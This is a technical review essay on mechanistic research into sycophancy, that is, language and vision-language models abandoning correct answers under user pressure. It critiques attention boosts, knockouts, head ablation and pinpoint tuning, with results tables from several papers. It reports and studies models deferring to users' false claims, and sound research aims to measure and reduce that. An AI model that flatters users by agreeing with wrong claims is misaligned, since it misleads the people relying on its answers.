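In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) varied both the evidence and the user's message. They gave 19 open models 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessments and asked how much confidence each claim deserved: very high, high, medium or low. Some prompts contained only the claim, while others added a description of the evidence, that description plus the gaps in research, or both plus the experts' explanation of their confidence rating. The user either applied no pressure or pressed for a wrong rating by stating a belief, expressing doubt or citing other researchers.

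Without pressure, Mistral-7B rated 52.9% of the bare claims correctly. When the user cited other researchers, accuracy was:

| Model | Claim only | Evidence added | Research gaps added | Experts' explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

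Evidence helped Mistral and Qwen withstand the pressure, but Llama and Gemma did worse until the prompt included the experts' explanation. Attention alone doesn't easily explain this, because each addition gives the attention heads more evidence to attend to and, other things being equal, dilutes the user's message. The content of the text probably mattered more, since a list of research gaps gives a model reasons to accept the low rating that users usually wanted. Koneru and colleagues didn't measure attention, so their results only hint at this. The recovery in the last column may partly reflect copying, because the experts' explanation often names the confidence level.

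The user in this study is always wrong and adds "Please rate it accordingly", so some models may have been following an instruction rather than changing their assessment. Accuracy can also make an insensitive model look robust. Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2% on the bare claims both with and without the appeal to other researchers, but 53.9% of the claims are rated "high", so a model that always answered "high" would score almost the same.

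Unlike the sycophancy rate, accuracy also reflects answers that were wrong without pressure. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave in more often when their answers were already wrong without pressure.

### Resampling the model's reasoning

Researchers can also change the model's own words. *Sycophantic Anchors* does this with science questions that the models usually answered correctly when asked neutrally. In each conversation, the user describes personal stakes or doubts over several turns and then suggests a wrong answer. The researchers cut the model's reasoning after each sentence and had the model complete it 20 times from there. If $A_k$ is the share of completions that reach the correct answer after the first $k$ sentences, the importance of sentence $k$ is

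$$\mathrm{Imp}_k=A_{k-1}-A_k.$$

A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if it lowers that share by at least 50 percentage points. In one conversation, the user suggests "tidal waves" as part of the answer to a question about tectonic plates and says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village. The model reasons correctly for four sentences, then cites the tsunami in the fifth and begins to favour the user's answer.

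The main analysis covers 509 conversations with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 101 of which ended in sycophancy. Strong anchors appeared in 87% of the sycophantic replies but only 13% of the correct ones. Sycophantic anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. The paper concludes that sycophantic reasoning depends on individual sentences, while correct reasoning is spread over many.

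Part of that contrast follows from arithmetic. The importance scores in a reply of $T$ sentences add up to $A_0-A_T$, the total fall in accuracy. If a model starts with an 80% chance of answering correctly, accuracy must fall by a net 80 points over a reply that ends up wrong. A reply that ends up right has a net gain of only 20 points, so it can't contain a 50-point rise unless accuracy fell first.

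The number of anchors also suggests they are less decisive than their name implies. The researchers counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 replies. If accuracy never recovered, each reply could contain at most two falls of 50 points, for a total of 1,018. The model must therefore often have moved back towards the correct answer after one of these sentences.

Resampling measures the total effect of a sentence compared with whatever the model would have written instead. If the model would usually have written a paraphrase, the sentence appears unimportant even if its content was decisive. Resampling also doesn't show whether later tokens attended to the sentence itself or whether the sentence mattered because of what the model wrote next.

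The paper also argues that the prompt alone does not determine the outcome, because linear probes detected sycophancy better at the anchor than at the end of the prompt. This evidence is convincing for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where probe accuracy rose from 55.1% at the end of the prompt to 72.9% at the anchor. In the smallest model, accuracy was already 68.3% at the end of the prompt and rose only to 76.8%, so much of the detectable difference was present before the model wrote anything.

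### A minimal crossed design

A better test would vary the evidence and the user's opinion independently. Suppose the original video shows a glass table. A researcher could make a second version in which the table is out of view and a third in which it is wooden. With each version, the user says that the table is glass, says that it is wooden, or sends a neutral message of the same length. This gives nine conditions, with the user's claim right or wrong about the original video:

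| | User gives no opinion | User says glass (right) | User says wood (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass table (evidence present) | Can the model see the material? | Does it accept a true claim? | Does it give in? |
| Table out of view (evidence absent) | What does it guess? | How far does the claim alone move it? | Does the opposite claim move it as far? |
| Wooden table (evidence contradictory) | Does its answer follow the video? | Does it give in here too? | Does it accept a claim that is now true? |

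Pressure has to run in both directions. If $L$ is the logit of "glass" minus the logit of "wood", then for any one video

$$\text{pull}=\frac{L_{\text{says glass}}-L_{\text{says wood}}}{2},\qquad \text{shift}=\frac{L_{\text{says glass}}+L_{\text{says wood}}}{2}-L_{\text{silent}}.$$

The pull is the effect of which answer the user names, and the shift is the effect of receiving any claim. Guo and Cui found in simulations that the two effects could not be told apart when pressure ran in only one direction.

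The contradictory video is needed to tell whether the user's words outweigh the evidence or weaken it. Here are invented values of $L$ for both cases:

| Video | No opinion | User says wood, claim outweighs the video | User says wood, claim weakens the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass table | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Table out of view | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| Wooden table | −4 | −9 | −3 |
| Difference between glass and wooden | 8 | 8 | 2 |

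With the glass table, the answer flips by the same amount in both cases. But in the first case, replacing the glass table with a wooden one still moves $L$ by 8, so the evidence has lost none of its influence on the logits. In the second case, the same replacement moves $L$ by only 2. Researchers should make this comparison in logits, because probabilities close to 0 or 1 would make the first case look like the second.

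Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Koneru and colleagues don't include a user who is right. Guo and Cui cross evidence with pressure in 36 scenarios, but both always favour the same conclusion, so the model never has to choose between them. In *BeliefScope*, evidence moved Qwen3-8B's judgments more than pressure did (0.35 against 0.12), but when the model recommended an action, pressure moved the recommendation by 0.18 and evidence had no clear effect. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) uses 200 prompts in which the evidence either supports or contradicts the claim behind the pressure, and pairs each prompt with a version that has the same evidence but no pressure.

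Even if the evidence's influence fell from 8 to 2, attention may not be the cause. The same nine results could occur if the attention heads copied the evidence and an MLP then erased it.

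## Raising or blocking attention to the evidence

A researcher can also change the attention weights directly, without changing the prompt. Li and colleagues did this in three image models, raising attention to the image while a user pressed for a wrong answer. The models gave in less often, and the researchers concluded that weak attention to the image is a cause of sycophancy. But raising attention to the image also lowers attention to the user, which could make the models give in less often even if they use the image no better.

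### From trained models to a hypothesis about attention

The MM-SY benchmark has 1,500 questions about photographs, 150 from each of ten categories such as colour, counting and sport. In the first round, the model picks one of four options. If the answer is right, the user pushes for a particular wrong option in a suggestive, polite or blunt tone, and the model answers again. If the answer is wrong, the user proposes the right option.

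LLaVA-1.5 went along with the user almost every time. Li and colleagues tried to change this with a prompt that told the model to be confident, and with two kinds of training. For fine-tuning, they added 1,000 dialogues to the model's ordinary training data, some where it rejects a false objection and others where it accepts a true one. For preference training, they used 10,000 examples to reward the right answer over the wrong one in both situations.

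| LLaVA-1.5 | First-round accuracy | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate | Correction without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| Prompt urging confidence | 84.7% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 88.1% | 25.4% | 42.1% | 24.6% |
| Preference-trained | 84.3% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

The last column is the share of wrong answers that the model corrected when the user gave a hint but not the right answer. The fine-tuned model accepted true objections more readily than false ones. The preference-trained model rejected nearly all objections, even though its training had rewarded accepting true corrections.

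Li and colleagues then compared attention in the original and trained versions. In 800 conversations where the user pressed for a wrong answer, they divided the average attention weight on an image token by the average weight on a text token. This ratio was similar across versions up to layer 15 of 32. In later layers it was higher in the trained versions, and highest in the preference-trained one. The researchers inferred that too little attention to the image in the later layers causes sycophancy because the model makes too little use of what the image shows.

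The comparison can't establish that. Training changed many things about the model at once, and the extra attention may be a by-product. The version with the most attention to the image accepted only 1.7% of true corrections, so the ratio may reflect how much a model ignores its user. Every conversation in the comparison contained pressure, so the comparison also doesn't show that pressure had lowered attention.

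### What the boost did

Li and colleagues did treat the idea as a hypothesis, and they tested it by raising the scores of image tokens before the softmax:

$$e'_i=\begin{cases}e_i+\lambda\,|e_i| & \text{if } i \text{ is an image token}\\ e_i & \text{if } i \text{ is a text token.}\end{cases}$$

The absolute value ensures that negative scores also go up. They set $\lambda$ to 0.9 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.4 for BLIP-2 and 1.1 for InstructBLIP.

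| Model | Boosted layers | First-round accuracy | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate | Correction without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 84.7% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| | 1–32 | 23.3% | 39.7% | 15.4% | – |
| | 1–16 | 26.8% | 27.8% | 1.4% | – |
| | 16–32 | 88.3% | 64.4% | 67.0% | 10.3% |
| BLIP-2 | None | 71.9% | 38.3% | 25.6% | 11.2% |
| | 1–32 | 61.6% | 25.8% | 28.7% | – |
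| | 1–16 | 62.9% | 33.9% | 22.9% | – |
| | 16–32 | 71.5% | 34.3% | 24.5% | 2.8% |
| InstructBLIP | None | 78.0% | 68.8% | 71.4% | 2.7% |
| | 1–32 | 33.5% | 32.0% | 0.1% | – |
| | 1–16 | 43.8% | 51.7% | 11.0% | – |
| | 16–32 | 69.7% | 59.6% | 62.0% | 15.2% |

Boosting the early layers lowered LLaVA's first-round accuracy to about the level of guessing among four options, so its lower sycophancy rates in those rows mean little. Boosting only layers 16 to 32 preserved its accuracy and cut its sycophancy rate by 30 points, but also cut its correction rate by 32. InstructBLIP lost about nine points on both rates and eight points of accuracy. BLIP-2 barely changed. Its largest fall in sycophancy came from boosting all the layers, which also raised its correction rate slightly but lowered its accuracy by ten points.

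The formula raises the scores of image tokens unevenly. With $\lambda=0.9$, a score of 3 becomes 5.7, a score of 0 stays at 0 and a score of −4 becomes −0.4. Before the softmax divides by the total, this multiplies the weight of the best-matching patch by about 15 and the weight of the worst-matching patch by about 37. With InstructBLIP's value of 1.1, scores of −4 and −1 become 0.4 and 0.1, so the worse match outranks the better one. The boost therefore adds attention to the image in general, much of it probably on patches unrelated to the question. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) systematically removed image tokens and found that only a sparse subset carried the information about an object, while many tokens with high attention weights were unimportant.

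### More image, less user

Suppose an attention head gives a score of 1 to an image token and 2 to a token from the user's objection. Softmax gives the image token 27% of the attention and the objection token 73%. With $\lambda=0.9$, the image token's score rises to 1.9, so its share rises to 47.5% and the objection token's share falls to 52.5%. The head now copies 28% less from the objection, even though the objection token's score hasn't changed. In a real attention row, the boost shrinks the weight on every text token by the same factor, including those in the question, the options and the model's first answer.

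A lower sycophancy rate could therefore mean that the model uses the evidence better or just that it gives less weight to what users say. True objections help distinguish the two. A model that made better use of the image would reject more false objections but should still accept true ones, because the image supports them. A model that gave less weight to users would accept fewer objections, whether true or false.

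LLaVA's results look like the latter. With layers 16 to 32 boosted, its sycophancy and correction rates both fell to 68% of their original values. A model that ignored its user in a random 32% of conversations, and otherwise behaved as before, would have produced almost exactly these figures. InstructBLIP's rates both fell to 87% of their original values. BLIP-2's sycophancy rate fell to 90% of its original value and its correction rate to 96%, which slightly suggests better use of the image. Fine-tuning LLaVA instead reduced its sycophancy rate to 27% of its original value and its correction rate to 43%.

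Subtracting the sycophancy rate from the correction rate shows a similar pattern, with a gap of 4.0 points in the original LLaVA, 2.6 after the boost and 16.7 after fine-tuning. This gap is only a rough measure because the two rates come from different questions. The correction rate covers questions that the model first got wrong, where it was probably less certain and would change its answer more easily even without using the image. The boost was also active in the first round, so it changed which questions fell into each group.

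Rates close to 100% also leave little room for a gap between them, a problem that odds avoid. In the original model, the odds of accepting a true correction were 4.0 times the odds of accepting a false one. This ratio fell to 1.1 after the boost and 2.1 after fine-tuning. On that scale, even fine-tuning made the model less discriminating, though the boost did so more. The boost did not make LLaVA better at telling true objections from false ones on either scale.

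### The case for better use of the image

Li and colleagues can reasonably reply that the boost in the later layers didn't just damage LLaVA, since its first-round accuracy rose from 84.7% to 88.3% and its average on six general benchmarks barely changed (61.6 to 61.4). They had also chosen those layers from the trained models before testing them, and the later layers did work better, as predicted. Their best evidence is how often the models corrected a wrong answer when the user hadn't supplied the right one. That rate rose from 3.0% to 10.3% in LLaVA and from 2.7% to 15.2% in InstructBLIP. The models couldn't have made these corrections by copying the user, and a model that had merely become less responsive to the user would have kept its wrong answer.

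The higher accuracy suggests that the original LLaVA underused the image. But the first round contains no objection, so the model could be accurate there and still give the user's objection less weight in the second. The difference between layers is weaker evidence than it appears, because changes to early layers can also disrupt the model when the user applies no pressure. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) reweighted attention while models counted objects. Aggressive changes in early layers failed badly, while nearly all the viable changes in Qwen2.5 barely changed accuracy.

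A rise in how often models correct their mistakes without being given the answer would be stronger evidence that the boost improves their use of the image, but the results are mixed. In BLIP-2 the correction rate fell from 11.2% to 2.8%. InstructBLIP's rate rose, but its first-round accuracy fell by the equivalent of about 125 questions. Its new mistakes may have been easy to correct, since the model could answer those questions without the boost. LLaVA's rate rose from 3.0% to 10.3% without a fall in accuracy, but this rests on few questions. Out of 1,500, the model got about 230 wrong before the boost and 175 after it, so the number of corrections rose from about 7 to 18. Less stable answers might account for some of these, because a model that switched to another option at random would be right a third of the time. Most likely, the boost improved LLaVA's use of the image a little, and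 most of the fall in sycophancy came from weakening the user's influence.

A remedy can also work without acting on attention at all. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, had a language model rewrite the user's leading question $x_l$ as a neutral one $x_n$. They ran the image model on both and combined the logits:

$$(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y\mid x_n)-\alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y\mid x_l).$$

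Contrasting the logits from neutral and leading questions reduced sycophancy in all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested. If the right answer leads by 2 after the neutral question and trails by 1 after the leading one, then with $\alpha=1$ it leads by 5. But if the right answer trails by 1 after the neutral question and a true hint would put it ahead by 2, the same formula leaves it trailing by 4. Their benchmark couldn't detect this harm because all its leading questions contradicted the truth. The method's success isn't evidence that a lack of contrasted logits caused the sycophancy, and in the same way, the success of an attention boost isn't evidence that a lack of attention caused it.

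### Boosts in research on hallucination

Researchers have tried many more attention boosts against hallucination, in which an image model describes things that aren't in the picture, and some of them used better controls. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, point out that raising image attention also reduces the influence of everything else in the input. They studied the tendency of LLaVA-1.5 to answer "yes" to almost any question. In the last eight layers, they took all the attention that one part of the input received and gave it to another part. The system prompt, which here includes the attention sink at the start of the sequence, was a useful donor because it often holds over 70% of the attention. On HallusionBench, a set of questions where "yes" is correct 42% of the time, the results were:

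| Attention moved | Accuracy | Both questions in a pair right | Answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 9.8% | 89.8% |
| From the user's question to the image | 47.2% | 10.2% | 83.4% |
| From the system prompt to the image | 51.5% | 15.1% | 65.8% |
| From the system prompt to the user's question | 58.0% | 23.3% | 39.1% |

Raising attention to the image helped, but raising attention to the user's question helped more. If Chan and colleagues had tested only the boosts to the image, the improvement would have looked like proof that the model attended too little to it. The transfers differ in size, however, because much more attention could be taken from the system prompt than from the question.

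Part of the improvement may also come from a general shift towards answering "no". When Chan and colleagues split the system prompt's attention between the image and the question, the model answered "yes" less often on MME as well. Half the correct answers on that benchmark are "yes", but the model's rate of "yes" answers fell from an already low 42% to 29%, and its accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.8%. A boost that corrects a bias on one benchmark can therefore create the opposite bias on another. Chan and colleagues suggest that broad impressions of an image help on MME, and that attention to the system prompt supports them.

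*Focus Matters* (2026) included a control that MM-SY lacks. It amplified the value vectors of image tokens with low attention, then applied changes of the same size to high-attention tokens and to random ones. Hallucination increased most with the low-attention tokens, so amplification alone does not explain the increase. This result also casts doubt on MM-SY's formula, which gives some of its largest boosts to patches with strongly negative scores. *SAVAA* (2026) found that boosting image attention uniformly introduced new hallucinations and left some old ones in place. *AdaIAT* (2026) reduces hallucination by raising attention to the text the model has already written, with a separate factor for each head.

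Several of these boosts rest on the assumption that a hallucinating model attends too little to the image. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5, the main model in MM-SY. In layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image peaked, it was about the same for real and hallucinated objects. When the researchers masked the image regions that had attracted the most attention and ran the model again, about two thirds of the hallucinations disappeared. The rest persisted while attention moved to other regions, which suggests that they came from the model's expectations about the scene. *HaloProbe* (2026) found that word position confounds the usual comparison between hallucinated and correct words. Attention to the image declines as a description goes on, and among words at the same position, it was often as high for hallucinated words as for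 correct ones, or higher.

The evidence is just as divided when text contradicts an image. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, gave image models chest X-rays with reports that didn't match. In InternVL2-8B, attention from text to the image was slightly lower for mismatched pairs. A random mismatched pair had higher attention than a random matched pair 44% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if there were no difference. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) found the reverse in the last third of the layers of InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL, where the image's share of attention rose when a document was misleading. Within the misleading cases, though, every model tended to follow the text more when the image's share was low. Both papers call their attention evidence correlational. If attention to the image rises under conflict in some models, boosting it in those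 models can't be restoring attention that the conflict took away.

### Blocking attention

Attention knockout instead blocks attention from some tokens to others. The experimenter sets the attention scores for those connections to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a weight of zero. For example, a researcher could stop the final position from attending to the user's objection. If a model that would have given in now keeps its answer, its reversal depended on that connection.

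If blocking a path has no effect, the model can do without that path but may still normally use it. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, blocked the final position from attending to the image in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B. Accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points on any of six tasks. But activation patching showed that the model normally recognises objects by attending from the final position to the image. With that path blocked, it got the information from the positions of the question's words, which already held a copy. Blocking those positions from attending to the image lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points for recognising objects in photographs, but by 34.9 points for judging how two objects were positioned.

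When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, the words of the prompt carried more of the information about the object. MM-SY lists four options, so the final position in LLaVA may also get much of its visual information from text. Raising attention to the image by reducing attention to the text would then suppress part of the evidence along with the user's words.

Knockout results also depend on the length of the model's reply. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) blocked attention to the image during the reply but kept everything that Qwen2.5-VL-32B had computed earlier. Short answers lost no accuracy as long as the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image. Step-by-step answers lost accuracy, but on a counting task the loss was small if the block began only after the first 64 tokens of the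 reply.

Osaka and colleagues compared each knockout with a run that was identical except for the knockout. They also varied the text in the prompt. A description that included the colours needed for the answer made the model robust to the knockout, while unrelated text of the same length did not. In MM-SY, the model answers immediately with an option. If LLaVA resembles Qwen in this respect, extra attention to the image at that position would add little evidence and would work mainly by reducing the text's influence.

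Knockout can also distort a run, because blocking some tokens raises the attention weights on the rest. Suppose a head gives the image 30% of its attention, the user's objection 20% and everything else 50%. Blocking the image raises the objection to 28.6% and the rest to 71.4%. If the model then gives in, the cause could be the loss of the image or the extra attention to the objection. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses a gentler version, which blocks every token except the first and the current one. The first token is an attention sink, so it can usually take up the spare weight without adding much content. A similar approach could move only the image's 30% to the first token and leave the objection at 20%.

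The size of the change in attention also matters. In the video models that Sethuraman and colleagues studied, false claims lowered attention to the video by at most about 15 percentage points, while a knockout removes all of it. A reversal after complete removal would show only that the model needs the video, which is already expected. A fair test would lower attention only as much as pressure does.

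*Back to the Question* (2026) has a design that would transfer well to sycophancy. It adds irrelevant images to the prompt of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and blocks the text from attending to them, a few layers at a time. As a control, it hides those images from every other token, which amounts to deleting them. It evaluates each block separately on 2,323 cases that the model got wrong because of the irrelevant images and 4,118 that it still got right. Blocking in the middle layers was the most promising. A study of sycophancy could block attention to the user's objection in the same way and report separately on the answers that the model had reversed and those it had kept. An average over both groups could hide that a block corrects reversed answers but spoils ones the model had kept, which would make it a poor remedy.

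### Telling better use of evidence from listening less

A few controls would separate the two readings of the MM-SY boost:

| Control | If the model uses the evidence better | If the model listens less |
|---|---|---|
| Boost an unrelated image, with the model's first answer left in the conversation | The benefit disappears | The model resists just as well |
| Boost the real image but hold the user's share of attention fixed | Sycophancy still falls | Sycophancy hardly changes |
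| Boost neutral text until the user's share falls by the same amount | Sycophancy hardly changes | Sycophancy falls as much as with the image |
| Let the user give true corrections | The model still accepts most of them | It rejects more of them |

If the user's share is held fixed, the image's extra attention must come from somewhere else. For example, if a head gives 20% of its attention to the image, 30% to the user and 50% to the remaining text, the boosted shares could be 40%, 30% and 30%. Chan and colleagues do this by moving attention from the system prompt to the image. In the control with neutral text, the image might stay at 20% while the user falls to 15% and a neutral sentence receives the other 15%. The results could also fall between the two columns, which would show how much each effect contributes.

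The size of the boost also needs a justification. A value of $\lambda$ that suits one model may push another far beyond its normal attention to the image. Copying the attention pattern from a run without user pressure would avoid choosing a value.

True and false objections should also concern the same questions. Osaka and colleagues wrote the model's first reply themselves to control the conversation, and a study of sycophancy could do the same. For each question, the researcher would write a right first answer in one conversation and a wrong one in another, and have the user object to both. The researcher would then measure the correction rate and the sycophancy rate on the same images, which would make the gap between them much easier to interpret.

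It may be hard to reduce sycophancy without also losing some of a model's responsiveness to reliable information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) searched for the 1,000 model parameters whose removal best suppressed sycophancy and, separately, for those whose removal best suppressed updating on information from reliable sources. The two sets shared about a third of their parameters. For comparison, repeating the sycophancy search with different random samples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, and a control search based on recalling facts gave far less overlap. Removing the sycophancy parameters also changed how the model updated on reliable sources.

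Still, a remedy can reduce unwanted reversals without preventing many wanted updates. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) reports both rates for Qwen3.5-4B. One of the prompts it used for comparison cut unwanted reversals from 36.9% to 23.9%, a drop of about a third, as with the boost in LLaVA, but wanted updates fell only from 61.9% to 59.0%.

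## Silencing and steering attention heads

Boosting or blocking attention changes where a head reads. Researchers can also leave the attention weights alone and change what the head adds to the residual stream. *Ablation*, or silencing, replaces the head's output with something uninformative. If the model then gives in less often, its sycophancy depended on that output. *Steering* adds a chosen vector to the output. If this changes how often the model gives in, the vector can influence the behaviour, but the model may not normally work that way. Researchers often choose where to steer with linear probes, which show only that information about the behaviour can be read at that point.

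### What replaces a silenced head

A head's output is a vector, so a researcher who silences the head has to put some other vector in its place:

| Ablation | Replacement | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything the head adds |
| Mean | The head's average output over many prompts | Whatever varies between those prompts |
| Resample | The head's output on another prompt, drawn at random | The same, but it receives the other prompt's information instead |

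*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes the mean over 20,000 examples, separately for each position in the prompt. It also tests a constant vector chosen by optimisation.

The choice between mean and zero ablation can reverse a result. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is correct, and a head adds 4 to the logit of "yes" if the claim is true and 2 if it is false. If half the claims are true, the head adds 3 on average. On a false claim, mean ablation raises the logit by 1, so the model becomes more likely to agree. Zero ablation lowers it by 2, because it also removes the head's average contribution to "yes", so the model becomes less likely to agree. A researcher who used only zero ablation might conclude that the head promotes deference, although its output depends only on whether the claim is true.

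*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation because they preserve whatever is constant across the prompts and keep activations closer to those the model normally produces. Zero ablation sets a head's output to an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received from that head. The model may then make errors because its internal state is unfamiliar, not because it lacks the head's information. A mean can also be unfamiliar if the head's normal outputs fall into two clusters and the mean lies between them.

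### Backup heads and self-repair

A head is *necessary* for a behaviour if silencing it stops the behaviour, and *sufficient* if silencing all the other heads doesn't. If it takes both head A and head B to make a model give in, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. If either head alone can make the model give in, each is sufficient, and the model still gives in when only one of them is silenced.

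Later layers can also compensate for a silenced component, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, by Rushing and Nanda (2024), measured this for single heads. They compared a head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the change in that logit when they resampled the head. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and silencing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. In Pythia-1B, many heads showed some repair over a million tokens of text. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted better without the head.

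Some of the repair comes from the rescaling step just before the model computes its logits. This step divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Silencing a head often shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer with direct effect $D$, where nothing else can respond and the replacement has no direct effect of its own, the change is

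$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}-\frac{S}{S'}\,D.$$

If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, silencing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, even though the head had supported the token. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zeroed a head in the last layer of a small model, and estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

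Because of self-repair, an ablation that changes nothing is poor evidence that the head did nothing. Controls are needed when the model's behavior does change, since removing any part of a model can do damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the components that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. Silencing a task's own components usually hurt more than silencing random ones. But it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than silencing the components found for the other tasks, or 5.4 points more with a second selection method. MLPs shared between tasks explain much of this, so the problem may be smaller for sets that contain only attention heads. Even so, a study of sycophancy should also silence heads chosen for an unrelated task.

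### Pinpoint tuning

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, made an early attempt to tie sycophancy to particular heads, working mainly with Llama-2-13B and using pushback that gave no argument or evidence. To rank the heads, they copied each head's output from a run in which the user wrote "I do think that is true, are you sure?" into a run in which the user wrote "I don't think that is true". They measured how far this moved the model from "Apologies" towards "Yes, I'm sure". About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect.

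The 64 highest-ranked heads gave the challenge 46% of their attention, against 15% for other heads. Chen, Huang and colleagues knew that researchers dispute whether attention explains a model's behavior, so they also silenced the heads, one after another. The share of replies with an apology fell from 100% to 18%, and accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to 44% (40% according to the caption of their graph). Versions of the model that they later trained got only about 47% to 49% of questions right before any challenge, so accuracy had little room to rise further, and the smaller change in accuracy doesn't mean that most reversals survived.

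Their replacement vector was each head's mean over the prompts in which the user agreed with the answer. The intervention therefore removed the signs of a challenge and may also have added signs of approval, and either change could have stopped the apologies.

They then trained only the 64 selected heads, a method they call pinpoint tuning. In the training conversations, the model kept its right answers and corrected its wrong ones.

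| Llama-2-13B | Does not apologise | Keeps right answers | Score on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| All weights trained | 61.6% | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| 64 selected heads trained | 71.9% | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| 64 random heads trained | 60.1% | 74.1% | – |

Pinpoint tuning worked well as a remedy, since it reduced sycophancy without the loss in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about where sycophancy arises, because training 64 random heads achieved about four fifths of the improvement in keeping right answers. Training can teach a head to do something it did not do before. On survey questions where the user stated an opinion, pinpoint tuning reduced average agreement with the user only from 83.5% to 81.3%.

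### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for heads whose output depends on whether the user is right. The prompts name an answer to a trivia question and end with "Am I correct?" For each head $h$, Pandey averaged the outputs over 200 prompts with a wrong answer and 200 with a right one, and measured the length of the difference after the output matrix:

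$$w_h=\big\lVert(\bar o_h^{\text{wrong}}-\bar o_h^{\text{right}})\,W_O\big\rVert.$$

Pandey repeated this with different facts and no user opinion, asking the model whether a statement was true or false. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the rankings shared 40% to 87% of their top heads.

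Setting the 13 shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false claim in a single turn, not giving up an earlier answer. Accuracy on the true-or-false questions hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently helped the model disagree with users, but it could judge statements without them.

To check that this wasn't just the effect of removing large outputs, Pandey also silenced random heads with output matrices of the same size. The table gives the change in the logit gap between agreeing and disagreeing, with positive numbers towards agreement:

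| Model | Shared heads silenced | Size-matched random heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 |

The shared heads had a larger effect than the control in every model, though the difference was small in Mistral-7B. The control matches the size of the heads' weights, but apparently not their layers or the size of their outputs on these prompts. Random heads from the same layers would be a stricter comparison.

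Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern. It had agreed with every false claim, and zeroing the shared heads reduced its agreement by 61 percentage points. When Pandey used mean ablation instead, it still agreed every time. This is what we would expect if zeroing had removed a constant push towards "yes", as in the invented example above. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the true-or-false questions was 50% both before and after. Half the statements were true, so this was no better than guessing, and the unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the model's knowledge survived. In Gemma-2-2B, mean ablation also had a significant effect, so the result there doesn't depend on using zeros.

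Mean ablation was uninformative in the largest models. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of 57 of the 5,120 heads changed sycophancy by +3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. In Llama-3.3-70B, which agreed with only 3.5% of false claims before ablation, ablation added 3 points. Pandey attributes the first result to other heads supplying the same signal. Self-repair makes this plausible, but the result would look the same if the 57 heads didn't matter. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 in Llama-3.3-70B. That intervention removes the signal whichever heads wrote it, so it can't show that these heads were responsible. At this scale, the evidence for the heads' role comes from experiments that copy activations between runs.

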